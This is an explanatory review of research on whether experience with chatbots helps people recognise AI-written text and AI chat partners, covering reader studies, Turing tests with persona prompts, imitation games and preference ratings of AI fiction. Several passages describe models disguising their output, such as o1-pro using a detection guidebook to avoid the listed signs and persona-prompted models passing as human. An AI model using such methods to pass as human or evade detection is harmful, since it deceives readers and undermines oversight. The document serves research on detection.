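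The experts scored high on the first batch partly because nobody who scored below 90 per cent could join the group. The weakest got 54 right. The later batches don't have this problem, because the experts were chosen before they judged them. The experts did about as well on Claude's articles and the paraphrased ones as on the first batch, so lucky selection cannot explain their skill.

The selection does affect any statement about frequent users in general. Six of the ten recruits did not qualify, but some of them may have been good detectors, since a person who got each of the difficult articles right 80 per cent of the time would still fail the short trial about one time in four. If all ten had been guessing, about two would have passed the trial, but five did. The most natural reading is that frequent writing with LLMs makes high ability much more common without guaranteeing it, though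 ten people are too few to say how common.

The nine readers were not randomly assigned to use or avoid chatbots, so the experts may have differed from the others in other ways. People who edit for a living read closely, which may help them notice the patterns of AI text sooner. General ability could also matter. In a 2024 experiment by Chein and colleagues, as described by Milička and colleagues, people with higher non-verbal reasoning scores were better at telling AI texts from human ones, while time spent online or on a smartphone made no difference.

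The non-experts' backgrounds narrow the possible explanations a little. Three of the four worked with language, one as a writer, one in transcription and editing, and one as an English tutor and copywriter. They had little or no experience of LLMs, and their professional skill did not help them. The fourth worked in finance and used ChatGPT and two other models every day, though not for writing, and this did not help either. People may need both exposure to LLMs and the habit of attending to prose, or they may need to use the models specifically for writing. The study can only suggest this, because only one of the non-experts used LLMs daily for other purposes.

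The study's expert readers, who had no special training, distinguished the AI-written articles from the human-written ones almost perfectly. The articles therefore contained enough information to tell them apart, and the non-experts scored near chance because they failed to use it.

### Larger groups of readers

Other studies with more judges have found average accuracy ranging from chance to nearly 90 per cent. Who the judges were partly explains the differences.

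At the high end, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, report an average accuracy of 87.6 per cent for 19 judges. The texts came from 16 datasets in nine languages, and the human texts included news, student essays, tweets and peer reviews. The judges were all LLM researchers or practitioners, from final-year undergraduates who had already worked on AI text detection to postdoctoral researchers, and each judged texts in their native language. Wang and colleagues left out lay readers because they wanted to find the upper limit of human performance. Since all the judges were highly familiar with LLMs, the study cannot show how much that familiarity contributed to their accuracy.

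The task was also easier than the one Russell and colleagues set. Most judges saw a human text and an AI text on the same subject and had to pick the human one. On this task, an accuracy of 87.6 per cent corresponds to a d' of about 1.6, and a judge with that sensitivity and a neutral criterion would classify about 79 per cent of single texts correctly. Some judges also saw labelled examples first. Formatting may have helped too. AI texts often had bullet points and other formatting, while the human ones tended to be plain blocks of text, which Wang and colleagues suspect could be a by-product of collecting and converting them.

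The average covers scores from 50 to 100 per cent. A judge of Russian news was always right, and five judges of Chinese question-and-answer posts were right at least 99 per cent of the time. But one judge did no better than chance on Arabic tweets shown singly, and another did no better than chance on pairs of Vietnamese Wikipedia passages. Often only one person judged a dataset, so a low score could be due to the language, the kind of text or the judge. Wang and colleagues point out that tweets are short, and that models can easily imitate Wikipedia because they were trained on it many times.

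The judges then wrote new prompts telling the models how to avoid the differences they had noticed. With the same judges and models, average accuracy fell by 15 points to 72.5 per cent. The judges' familiarity with LLMs had not changed, so the drop came from the texts. A result for "GPT-4o" with simple prompts gives only a rough idea of how detectable the same model is when a careful user is trying to disguise its text.

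A pool with fewer specialists did much worse. *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026) collected verdicts from 214 people on 500 texts, half human and half AI, in ten genres. About 59 per cent of the verdicts were correct, and the judges leaned slightly towards "human". Two automatic detectors reached 88 per cent on the same material, so the texts contained far more useful information than the average judge picked up. Accuracy varied with the judges' personal characteristics, though not with their age. This is consistent with the average combining better and worse judges, but it is not evidence that chatbot use explains the difference between them.

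The most pessimistic finding comes from *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), which concludes that people cannot tell human from machine writing. Visitors to the study's website, JudgeGPT, read fragments of news and used sliders to rate whether a person or a machine had written each one and whether it was true. Across 2,318 judgements, the average ratings for human and machine fragments differed by only 0.04 standard deviations, well within what chance would produce.

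Their data support this only weakly, and only for the average visitor. About 98 per cent of the fragments were machine-written. If the judgements followed the same proportions, fewer than 50 concerned human writing, which leaves a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations. That is enough to rule out a large average difference, but it could easily miss a modest one, or a minority of skilled readers. The models were also old, with GPT-4o the newest and Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 among the others. The reported totals are also inconsistent. Loth and colleagues count 1,054 participants who each judged at least five fragments, which would make more than 5,000 judgements, but they report fewer.

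JudgeGPT's questionnaire asked visitors about their familiarity with AI, but the correlation Loth and colleagues report is with familiarity with fake news. People who considered themselves more familiar with fake news identified the source more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Because nearly every fragment came from a machine, anyone inclined to answer "machine" would score well. The correlation may therefore reflect greater suspicion (a difference in criterion) rather than a better ability to tell machine text from human text (sensitivity). *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) gives the same figure for 154 participants and 918 judgements, so the two results should not be counted as separate evidence.

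Doubts about whether a text is true can affect judgements about who wrote it. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), which uses the same kind of rating, participants correctly identified the source of 58.6 per cent of the AI-generated fake news but only 44.6 per cent of the AI-generated news that was true. They seem to have assumed that dubious stories came from a machine and believable ones from a person.

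These studies are compatible with Russell and colleagues' result. As the earlier arithmetic on mixed pools showed, a pool in which most people guess and a few are excellent will average in the fifties. So will a pool in which everyone is slightly better than chance. To tell the two apart, researchers have to look at the spread of individual judges' scores, with enough verdicts from each judge to distinguish skill from luck.

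### What happens when readers learn the answers

The study by Milička and colleagues comes closest to a causal experiment, which needs random assignment. They recruited 254 native speakers of Czech, mostly young and university-educated. GPT-4o wrote continuations of 672 Czech texts, ranging from fiction to administrative prose, and the researchers paired a passage of about 100 words from each with a passage from the real continuation. Each participant saw 17 of these pairs and tried to pick the human-written passage. A random half learned after every pair whether they had been right, and the others saw their results only at the end.

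The group without feedback was right 55.4 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 52.0 to 58.7), and the group with feedback 65.1 per cent (62.4 to 67.8). These correspond to d' values of about 0.19 and 0.55, so feedback nearly tripled sensitivity, though from a very low base. With feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5 per cent with each pair, which would more than double them between the first pair and the last, so the session average understates how accurate people had become by the end. Without feedback, accuracy did not change significantly as people saw more pairs. Kalashnikova and colleagues' participants barely improved with practice either.

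Before the experiment, all participants rated how often they used LLMs on an eight-point scale from never to every day. Frequent users did no better in either group. Milička and colleagues conclude that everyday interaction with AI does not by itself teach people to recognise its writing.

How strongly this contradicts Russell and colleagues depends on the margin of error. In the group without feedback, each step on the scale multiplied the odds of being right by 1.02, with a confidence interval of 0.90 to 1.15. Over the seven steps from one end of the scale to the other, the upper limit would multiply the odds by about 2.6. If people who never used LLMs were right 50 per cent of the time, daily users could then be right about 72 per cent of the time. The Czech data are compatible with no effect or a moderate one, but hard to reconcile with an effect of general chatbot use as large as the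 gap between Russell and colleagues' two groups.

Several differences between the studies could explain this. A 100-word passage has room for far fewer telltale names and phrases than an article of 600 or 700 words. The Czech participants reported only how often they used LLMs, so a student who asks for recipes and an editor who corrects AI drafts could give the same answer. Russell and colleagues kept only frequent users who passed a test, while Milička and colleagues kept everyone who paid attention.

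The two results may also be compatible if skill at recognising AI text depends on the kind of feedback that chatbot use provides. Someone who asks a chatbot a question knows that the answer comes from a machine, but usually has no human answer to compare it with and never has to guess the source. Someone who edits AI drafts professionally routinely compares them with their own prose and that of other writers. This resembles training with labelled examples, the only kind of training that significantly helped Clark and colleagues' workers. No one has yet tested this explanation by randomly assigning people to edit AI text for months.

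Feedback does not always help people recognise AI-written text. In experiments published in 2023, Jakesch and colleagues asked 4,600 participants to judge whether self-descriptions, such as job applications and dating profiles, were written by AI. Accuracy was between 50 and 52 per cent. Milička and colleagues note that immediate feedback did not improve accuracy in that study, but that the published account gives little detail about how the feedback was given. Such short profiles may contain too few reliable differences for people to learn. The Czech experiment used only one model and a single sitting, so its participants may have learned only GPT-4o's habits, and perhaps only temporarily.

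### Confidence without feedback

In the Czech experiment, inexperienced readers were most often wrong when they felt most certain. In the group without feedback, the odds of a correct answer fell by about 13 per cent with each extra point on a seven-point confidence scale, and at the highest level people were right less than half the time. The groups were equally confident on average, but feedback changed when people felt confident. At the top of the scale, participants who had received it were right much more often.

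A mistaken belief about readability seems to explain part of this. Participants found the AI text easier to read than the human one in about 70 per cent of pairs, but they assumed that the easier text was the human one. A fluent passage from GPT-4o could therefore make them confident in a wrong answer. Feedback weakened this assumption but didn't remove it. Participants without feedback also expected AI to write in a static, carefully prepared style, like an administrative document, so they misjudged human texts written that way.

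Among people without feedback, those who agreed more strongly that AI writes grammatically were more often right. This matches what Russell and colleagues found among their non-experts, who mistakenly expected the more grammatical text to be the human one. The result could be chance, because the Czech team asked nine questions about attitudes to AI and found no consistent pattern across them. Still, two independent groups of readers seem to have had the same misconception.

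Outside experiments, a teacher who is this confident that an essay is AI-written may accuse a student, even though the teacher could be wrong.

### Teachers, editors and other professionals

In a 2024 study summarised by Milička and colleagues, Fleckenstein and colleagues asked new and experienced teachers to judge whether essays were written by learners of English or by AI. The new teachers were generally unable to tell them apart. Experienced teachers did slightly better with good essays but failed with weak ones, perhaps because they did not realise that AI can write badly on request. Both groups were overconfident. The study compared teachers by teaching experience, a form of domain expertise that does not necessarily involve reading much AI text.

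Knowledge of the subject seems to matter little for recognising AI-written text. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, medical experts and humanities experts could both identify ChatGPT's texts on medical topics, and style and language were important for both groups.

Results for academic reviewers are less encouraging. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study by Hadan and colleagues in which reviewers of human-computer interaction papers did not do significantly better than chance at judging whether a person had written an abstract. According to Zaitsu and colleagues, Silva and colleagues found that members of journal editorial boards also struggled, but that those with previous experience of LLMs were more accurate. This effect is in the same direction as the one Russell and colleagues found, but in a different profession and without a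 search for exceptional performers. However, the study still compared people who had chosen to use LLMs with people who had not.

Some evidence comes from a study by Frank and colleagues, which tested people in the United States, Germany and China on AI-generated text, audio and images. Milička and colleagues report that accuracy in that study depended partly on people's familiarity with deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or pictures), how much they trusted others and how reflectively they reasoned. But familiarity with deepfakes differs from familiarity with chatbots, and a person who can spot a synthetic face may not know how ChatGPT tends to end an essay.

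### Public lists of signs

People who have never used a chatbot can now learn some of the signs of AI writing that heavy users know. Wikipedia's volunteer editors maintain a public guide called "Signs of AI writing", which describes stock phrases, inflated claims of importance and formatting habits. Newspapers and social media have spread other signs, such as the word "delve".

It is less certain whether a list of clues teaches the skill. Clark and colleagues' written advice on clues did not significantly improve their workers' accuracy. Russell and colleagues tested their guidebook on language models acting as detectors, but not on new human readers. The guidebook raised the share of the 150 AI articles that GPT-4o caught from 71 to 76 per cent, and the share of human articles it wrongly flagged from 7 to 9 per cent. When GPT-4o had to explain its reasoning, the guidebook raised the share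 of AI articles caught from 42 to 78 per cent. On the humanised articles, GPT-4o with the guidebook caught only 1 in 30, because o1-pro had used the same guidebook to avoid the signs it lists.

That experiment shows that the main weakness of a public list is that writers and developers can read it too. Four of the five human experts still caught the humanised articles. They noticed, for instance, that o1-pro now used real people's names but added titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." far more often than journalists do.

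A list of signs of AI writing can also shift readers' criterion without improving their sensitivity, making them more willing to accuse but no better at detecting. A reader who has just learned that AI often uses the word "crucial" will start to notice it in human writing, where it is also common. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews that raise this suspicion about books, allows that the accusations could come from people who know AI writing well and recognise it, from people who are mistaken, or from both.

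The spread of such lists also makes judges harder to classify. In 2021 a researcher could assume that almost nobody knew the signs. Now someone who never uses a chatbot may know a dozen of them from the internet, while a daily user who only asks for help with spreadsheets may know none. Asking judges how often they use chatbots would misclassify both people. A short test with labelled texts would show more directly what judges can recognise.

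## Questioning a live chat partner: why self-reported familiarity has predicted little

Researchers who run Turing tests have mostly relied on questionnaires to gauge judges' expertise, asking how much they know about language models and how often they use them. The answers usually do not predict who can tell a person from a machine in conversation. The fullest evidence comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), which reports three experiments with different groups of judges.

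### Three experiments with persona prompts

In each game, an interrogator typed messages to two hidden "witnesses" on a split screen, one a person and the other an AI system, and had to choose the person. The human witnesses had instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Jones and Bergen first ran the test with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, and then with 158 paid workers from Prolific, an online recruitment service. Games lasted up to five minutes. Each participant played up to eight, half as interrogator and half as witness, so the human witnesses always came from the same pool as the interrogators.

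OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B were each tested in two versions. One was given brief instructions to convince the interrogator that it was human, the rules, and some recent news. The other was also given a persona prompt describing a character to play. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, prints the persona prompt in full. The character is an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture and video games, writes very short replies with some slang, and leaves out full stops. GPT-4o, with brief instructions, and a version of ELIZA served as weaker opponents, to check that interrogators could spot a machine at all.

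Across both pools, when the models used the persona, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games and Llama in 56 per cent. Without the persona, the rates were 36 per cent for GPT-4.5 and 38 per cent for Llama. Interrogators picked ELIZA in 23 per cent of games and GPT-4o in 21 per cent.

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. If they had seen no difference between it and a person, they would have picked it about half the time. Their sensitivity (d') was about −0.9, so they noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, as GPT-4 did with the length of answers in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Jones and Bergen concede that, in one sense, a machine that does significantly better than people has failed a test of indistinguishability. They reply that some people also seem more human than others, and that the test measures how well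 a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human being.

The third experiment tested whether five minutes was too short. Another 205 Prolific workers played 396 games lasting 15 minutes, with a median of 22 messages per conversation, nearly three times as many as before. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 replaced it, with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, Llama 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. Prolific workers had picked Llama, with the same persona, in 65 per cent of the five-minute games. The extra time may have helped them a little, but a drop from 65 to 56 per cent would occur by chance about one time in nine.

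### The case that familiarity does not matter

At the end of each experiment, participants reported how well they understood LLMs and how often they used chatbots. Neither answer significantly predicted accuracy in any of the three experiments. In the 2025 version, Jones and Bergen remark that even people who did research with LLMs or used chatbots every day were no better than others. Some other characteristics predicted accuracy in only one pool. In the five-minute study, Prolific workers who considered AI more intelligent were less accurate, but this was not so among the undergraduates. Testing many characteristics will produce a few such results by chance.

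The evidence against an effect of familiarity is substantial, covering 489 people, more than 1,400 games, two kinds of participant pool and several models. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, an earlier experiment in which each interrogator spoke to a single witness, also found no significant effect of how often people used chatbots, although older interrogators were less accurate.

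If half of the Prolific interrogators in the five-minute study were frequent chatbot users, its 576 games would have given it an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap in accuracy of about 12 percentage points between them and the rest. It would almost certainly have detected a gap of more than 40 points, like the one between Russell and colleagues' expert and non-expert readers. But all three experiments could easily have missed a gap of five or six points.

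One larger test, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), did find an effect. Jones and Bergen analyzed 4,730 games that members of the public played on a website, each with a single witness. Interrogators who reported knowing more about LLMs were significantly more accurate (p = 0.012), and a check using d' gave similar results. Frequency of chatbot use again had no significant effect, so knowing about the models and using them may be different things. Accuracy also rose with the number of games a person had played (p < 0.001), which suggests that practice at the task helps.

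The AI witnesses in the public test were mostly easier to identify as AI than the later persona versions. Jones and Bergen tried dozens of combinations of model, prompt and settings, and the success rates of the GPT-4 versions they list ranged from 6 to 50 per cent. Knowledge may have helped interrogators identify the less convincing ones. The players had also reached a site about the Turing test through social media, so their knowledge may have varied more than that of a class of psychology students.

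### Undergraduates and online workers

The questionnaires predicted little, but the choice of pool made a clear difference. The table gives the AI's win rate in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games.

| AI system | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% |
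| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% |

Undergraduates identified the human more often than Prolific workers did against all six systems. Overall, they were right in 61 per cent of their games, compared with 47 per cent for the Prolific workers. The gap for Llama with the persona is too large to attribute to chance, since two equally accurate pools would differ that much only two or three times in a thousand.

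For the models without a persona, the choice of pool decides the headline. By Jones and Bergen's rule, a system passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50 per cent. Both models passed with the Prolific workers and failed with the undergraduates. A team that had recruited only online would have reported that GPT-4.5 needs no persona to pass, and a team that had recruited only on campus would have reported the opposite. (The pass is weak evidence in any case. GPT-4.5 won 42 per cent of 76 games, which leaves a margin of error of about 11 points either way.)

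Jones and Bergen suggest that the undergraduates had an advantage because they shared more with their human witnesses. A student can ask about campus lunch spots or use the latest slang, and see whether the reply sounds like another student's. The models had some of this knowledge, because their prompts for the undergraduate study placed them in San Diego and listed current psychology courses.

The two pools' questions give this explanation only limited support. Undergraduates asked more about logic and mathematics, while Prolific workers more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo. But undergraduates were more accurate with every type of question except one, so their choice of questions cannot explain most of the gap. If shared campus life were the main reason, their advantage should have been largest on local and social topics, but it was largest on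 logic, mathematics and current events.

The difference between the two pools' results may come more from the human witnesses than from the judges. The undergraduates had an average age of 21 and the Prolific workers 39, and each group supplied its own witnesses. On campus, a model playing a 19-year-old competed with real students, who may have written just as casually. The Prolific witnesses were on average twice that age, and some may have typed in full sentences and seemed stiff by comparison. The age gap could also explain why undergraduates caught the versions without a persona so often, because a polished reply stands out more next to a student's. Researchers could test this by having undergraduates question Prolific workers and vice versa. Without that experiment, the table shows that the pool mattered but not how much of the difference came from the judging.

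### Passing as a relation between imitator and judge

Sociologists have used the same kind of game for two decades to study groups of people. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* recounts how Harry Collins, who spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, realised he could more or less pass as one of them in conversation. He and Robert Evans use the term "interactional expertise" for fluency in a group's language without the ability to do what its members do. They test for it with an imitation game in which a genuine expert questions several people without knowing which one is only fluent.

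In their best-known experiment, colour-blind people pretended to have normal colour vision, and judges could not tell them from people who had it. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes Collins's explanation that colour-blind people have spent their whole lives surrounded by talk about colour. *Quantifying the Tacit* (Collins and Evans, 2014) turns the game into a general research method and reports trials with blind people and people with perfect pitch, and on subjects such as relations between men and women.

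Segersven and Henttonen (2026) sum up the research in *Cultural Competence in Context* by saying that judges succeed when their ability to find the right criteria exceeds the imitator's fluency. On this view, a pass depends on both the imitator and the judge. They mention a test among rock climbers in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A judge who had never climbed might well have accepted its answers.

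These games normally control for the judge's domain expertise, because the judge belongs to the group that the impostor is imitating. In an ordinary Turing test, every judge belongs to that group, since the machine is imitating a human. Judges may therefore differ less in what they know about people than in what they know about machines. But when the machine imitates a particular kind of person, the judge's knowledge of that kind of person matters again.

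Knowing the person being imitated can help judges a great deal. In another team's Individual Turing Test, described by Wellyanto and colleagues, a model used years of a specific person's private messages to imitate them, and it fooled strangers much more easily than acquaintances. Wellyanto and colleagues ran their own games among groups of three friends, with a human impostor, and interrogators identified the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds. It made no clear difference whether the interrogator or the impostor was closer to the person being imitated, though 30 rounds are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

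Children seem to learn through play that shared knowledge helps them spot an AI. Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting AI Impostors*, had small groups of middle-school students chat anonymously with one another and with AI doubles of each player. Over repeated games the students became more accurate at telling them apart, even though the doubles had more personal information to work with. The students first looked for clues in the language, and later for things that only people who knew each other would know. This is evidence that practice and common ground help, and it does not depend on how much the students used chatbots elsewhere.

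### Colloquial Finnish

In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran a three-party test in Finnish. They expected the model, ChatGPT 5.2, to fail because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard, and Finns are heavy users of digital technology. They described the experiment to the model and asked it to write the instructions for playing the human, so that their own skill at writing prompts wouldn't affect the result. They added only that each answer should be about as long as the human's, which removed length as a clue.

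Thirty-six people completed a game. They could ask whatever they liked, with no time limit, and the games took between 30 and 100 minutes. After each pair of answers, the judge said which was human, how confident they were, and why. Segersven and Henttonen counted the least confident verdicts as undecided and calculated an identification ratio:

(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided).

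The ratio is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if right and wrong verdicts balance. At the end of the games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, which gives 0.03. The model passed the researchers' preset criterion because this result did not differ significantly from chance. With so few judges, that criterion is not demanding. The plausible range for the ratio runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, and the top of that range corresponds to 68 per cent of judges being right.

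The judges' reasons are more informative than the total. In 23 of the 178 rounds of questions, judges cited colloquial language, always as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. A judge who applied the opposite rule would have been right in 15 of the 17 decided cases, so the answers contained useful information about their source that the judges misread.

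Segersven and Henttonen attribute such mistakes to outdated ideas of what AI can do. They count judges' "AI literacy" among the four things that determine the outcome of a Turing test, along with the model's competence, its prompt, and how many recognisable marks of membership the human players share. Judges wrote the mistaken belief down, so it certainly existed, but that doesn't show whether people who know more about AI are free of it. Of the 66 people who registered for the study, 83 per cent used language models and 18 per cent did so daily, but the researchers did not link these answers to the games, so nobody can check whether the daily users avoided the mistake.

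Some evidence from the games suggests that AI literacy helps judges. When judges based a verdict on the known abilities and limits of language models, they were right more often than wrong, with a ratio of 0.29. When they based it on language, the ratio was −0.35. But only 24 rounds had verdicts of the first kind, and the advantage fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

The human players' style may also have contributed to the error. The model had instructions to use everyday expressions and incomplete sentences. In the one exchange that Segersven and Henttonen print, the person answered in tidy standard Finnish, while the model wrote colloquially. The people who registered had an average age of 37 and came from a university's list of research volunteers. If many of them wrote carefully because they were taking part in a study, colloquial language would have been a poor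 sign that a player in these games was human, even for a judge who understood what the model could do.

### Why interrogators differ from readers

Several things could explain why familiarity seemed to matter so much for Russell and colleagues' readers and so little in live conversation. Poor measurement must be part of it. If a questionnaire sorts some judges into the wrong group, the two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose that half of all judges are skilled and half are not, that their accuracy differs by 30 points, and that the questionnaire misplaces a share *e* of each half. The gap that the researchers see will be

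30 × (1 − 2*e*).

If the questionnaire misclassifies a quarter of the judges, the gap shrinks to 15 points. If it misclassifies 35 per cent, the gap shrinks to 9 points, which Jones and Bergen's experiments could have missed. Such error rates are plausible with questions this crude, but nobody has measured how often the questionnaires misclassify people.

The small number of games per person is a less convincing explanation for the missing effect. Having few games makes each person's score unreliable, but it does not bias a comparison between large groups, whose precision depends mainly on the total number of games. It does prevent researchers from identifying a few exceptional interrogators. Each participant in the five-minute studies judged at most four games. If a pool of 100 people contained ten skilled interrogators who were right 75 per cent of the time and 90 people who were guessing,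 about three of the skilled interrogators and five or six of the guessers would get all four right. The researchers could not tell which of them to invite back. Russell and colleagues, by contrast, had 60 verdicts from each reader in the first batch alone.

Persona prompts may have removed the signs that judges familiar with AI rely on. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute experiments to automatic judges. The original interrogators had identified the human in 55 per cent of these games, with 69 per cent right when the AI had no persona but only 40 per cent when it had one. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer language model, fell from 96 per cent without the persona to 59 per cent with it. GPTZero, a commercial detector that uses statistical patterns in the text, was right in 89 per cent of all pairs,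 and the persona made little difference to its accuracy.

The conversations therefore contained plenty of information, even with the persona, but in a form that people find hard to use. Hager and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on how often each word appeared in the witnesses' replies, and it did no better than guessing. Knowing which words AI overuses, as Russell and colleagues' experts did, would help little in a chat where most replies have fewer than five words.

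Still, about half of the games in the five-minute experiments were against systems without a persona, and familiarity may have helped in those games and hurt in the others. People who know chatbots as polite, fluent and well informed may conclude that a curt, sloppy witness must be a person. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human for this reason, and one said an AI would not "be so rude". If familiarity raised accuracy by ten points in half of the games and lowered it by ten in the other half, the effects would cancel out in the average. Jones and Bergen report the effect of familiarity across all games together. Their transcripts and survey answers are public, so anyone could calculate it separately for the two kinds of opponent.

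Judges in a live conversation also need to be good at probing because, as Schnell notes, each question can build on the previous answers. Using a chatbot for work gives little practice in this, since the user wants helpful answers and has no reason to look for revealing ones.

Most of Jones and Bergen's interrogators did not probe very hard. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were most accurate when they said something strange or tried to override the model's instructions, and least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences, which models' training data covers extensively. The better approaches were rare, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that it is unclear whether the approaches themselves improved accuracy or whether the people who thought of them were more skilful in other ways. An experiment that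 taught these approaches to randomly chosen interrogators could separate the two explanations.

The five-minute games left little time for skilled questioning. The median conversation had eight messages, or about four questions with their answers. In a game of that length, an interrogator who noticed something odd in the second answer had perhaps two questions left to pursue it.

Taking part in a conversation seems to help judges in ways that reading the transcript does not. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) showed people the transcripts of earlier Turing tests. These readers were less accurate than the interrogators had been and did worse than chance overall. Interrogators know why they asked each question, and can follow up a suspicion that a later reader never has.

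Of these explanations, the persona's effect on accuracy has the most direct evidence, but its effect on the value of familiarity is still a conjecture. The distinction between probing and everyday use is plausible and fits what interrogators did, but none of these experiments measured probing skill separately. So far, they show that asking about chatbot use is a poor way to pick good interrogators, but not that all interrogators are equally good.

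### Specialist judges and the Kurzweil–Kapor bet

The obvious way to test whether expertise helps judges is to recruit people who study or test language models and compare them with everyone else. Jones and Bergen propose such a study to see whether anyone can reliably tell people from AI, but no published Turing test of a modern language model appears to have done this. The LLM researchers who took part in Jones and Bergen's studies were there by chance, and there were probably few of them, since the participants were psychology students or online workers.

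*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing judges by expertise. People and AI systems chatted in anonymous rooms of four for three minutes, and each participant was asked who was human. Thirteen of the 17 people had a background in computing, and their accuracy was 73 per cent. The other four came from three different fields, which is too few for a comparison. The AI systems were fairly small open models, and their messages were on average more than three times as long as people's. Participants reported their experience with AI when they joined, but the paper breaks down the results only by discipline.

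Older contests are no better guide. The Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test that ended in 2020, used what Jones and Bergen call "expert judges", but not every year's judges fit that description. The judges at the third contest were the editor of Education Week and seven other representatives of the media (Education Week, 1993), who were perhaps professional interviewers but not specialists in AI.

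The choice of judges could settle a well-known bet. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which are much stricter than those of the experiments above. Three judges each interview the computer and three people, for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human, and also do well when they rank all four candidates from least to most human.

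The rules require no expertise of the judges. Kurzweil notes that Turing did not specify how sophisticated a judge should be, but he doesn't specify it either. A committee of three, with one member for each side and a third who represents neither, uses its "best judgment" to appoint the judges. The only firm restriction is that judges must be people whose intelligence has no machine enhancement, internal or external, which seems to rule out consulting a detector such as GPTZero.

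With only three judges, the committee's choice carries great weight. If each judge independently has a chance *p* of taking the computer for a human, the chance that at least two of them do so is

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

The computer has a 65 per cent chance of fooling at least two of three judges if it fools each of them 60 per cent of the time, but a 10 per cent chance if it fools each of them 20 per cent of the time. Kapor's side therefore has good reason to ask for judges who probe chatbots for a living, and Kurzweil's side can answer that Turing wanted a jury with no expert knowledge of machines.

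## Preference ratings by specialists and by general readers

Preference ratings can't be checked the way an interrogator's guess about which witness is human can, because nobody has a correct answer for which of two stories is better written. When specialists and general readers choose differently, one group may have missed something, or the two may want different things from a text. In both cases, the winner can depend on how many of each group vote.

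### Trained writers and general readers on the same fiction

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared human writers with language models. Twenty-eight writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing each imitated one or more of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in a passage of up to 450 words. They worked from 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the new passage should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

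In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned 30 copies of GPT-4o, training each one further on the complete works of a different living author.

Readers then saw a human passage and an AI passage side by side, without labels, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the imitation closer to it in style. The trained readers were the 28 writers, none of whom judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates from the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific. Three trained readers and about 20 general readers judged each pair on each question, for a total of 10,920 judgements.

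| AI text | Question | Trained readers: odds ratio | Trained readers: AI win rate | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: AI win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Closer in style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Prompted | Better written | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned | Closer in style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Fine-tuned | Better written | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |

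The odds ratios are the figures that Chakrabarty and colleagues emphasise, and they are easy to misread. The researchers entered every judgement into their analysis twice, once for each passage, and compared the AI passage's odds of winning with the human passage's odds. If readers choose the AI with probability *p*, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the human passage's odds are the same fraction upside down. Dividing the first by the second gives

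odds ratio = [*p*/(1 − *p*)]².

The printed ratios are therefore squares of the odds of an AI win. The square root of 5.42 is 2.33, and odds of 2.33 correspond to a win rate of 70 per cent, which the researchers' own statistical model also predicts. General readers chose the fine-tuned AI's prose 2.3 times as often as the human's, not 5.4 times. Trained readers in the prompted condition chose the human passage about two and a half times as often as the AI one, although Chakrabarty and colleagues report a six- to eight-fold preference.

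The two groups' ratings differed greatly. When the AI was only prompted, trained readers clearly thought the human passages were better written, while general readers leaned towards the AI passages. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages on both questions, general readers by a wider margin.

The fine-tuned result is based on only 30 AI passages, one per author, and it varied widely between authors. With both groups of readers combined, the AI won 93 per cent of the quality judgements for Cheryl Strayed but 49 per cent for Kazuo Ishiguro. On style, it won 99 per cent for Roxane Gay and 18 per cent for Tony Tulathimutte.

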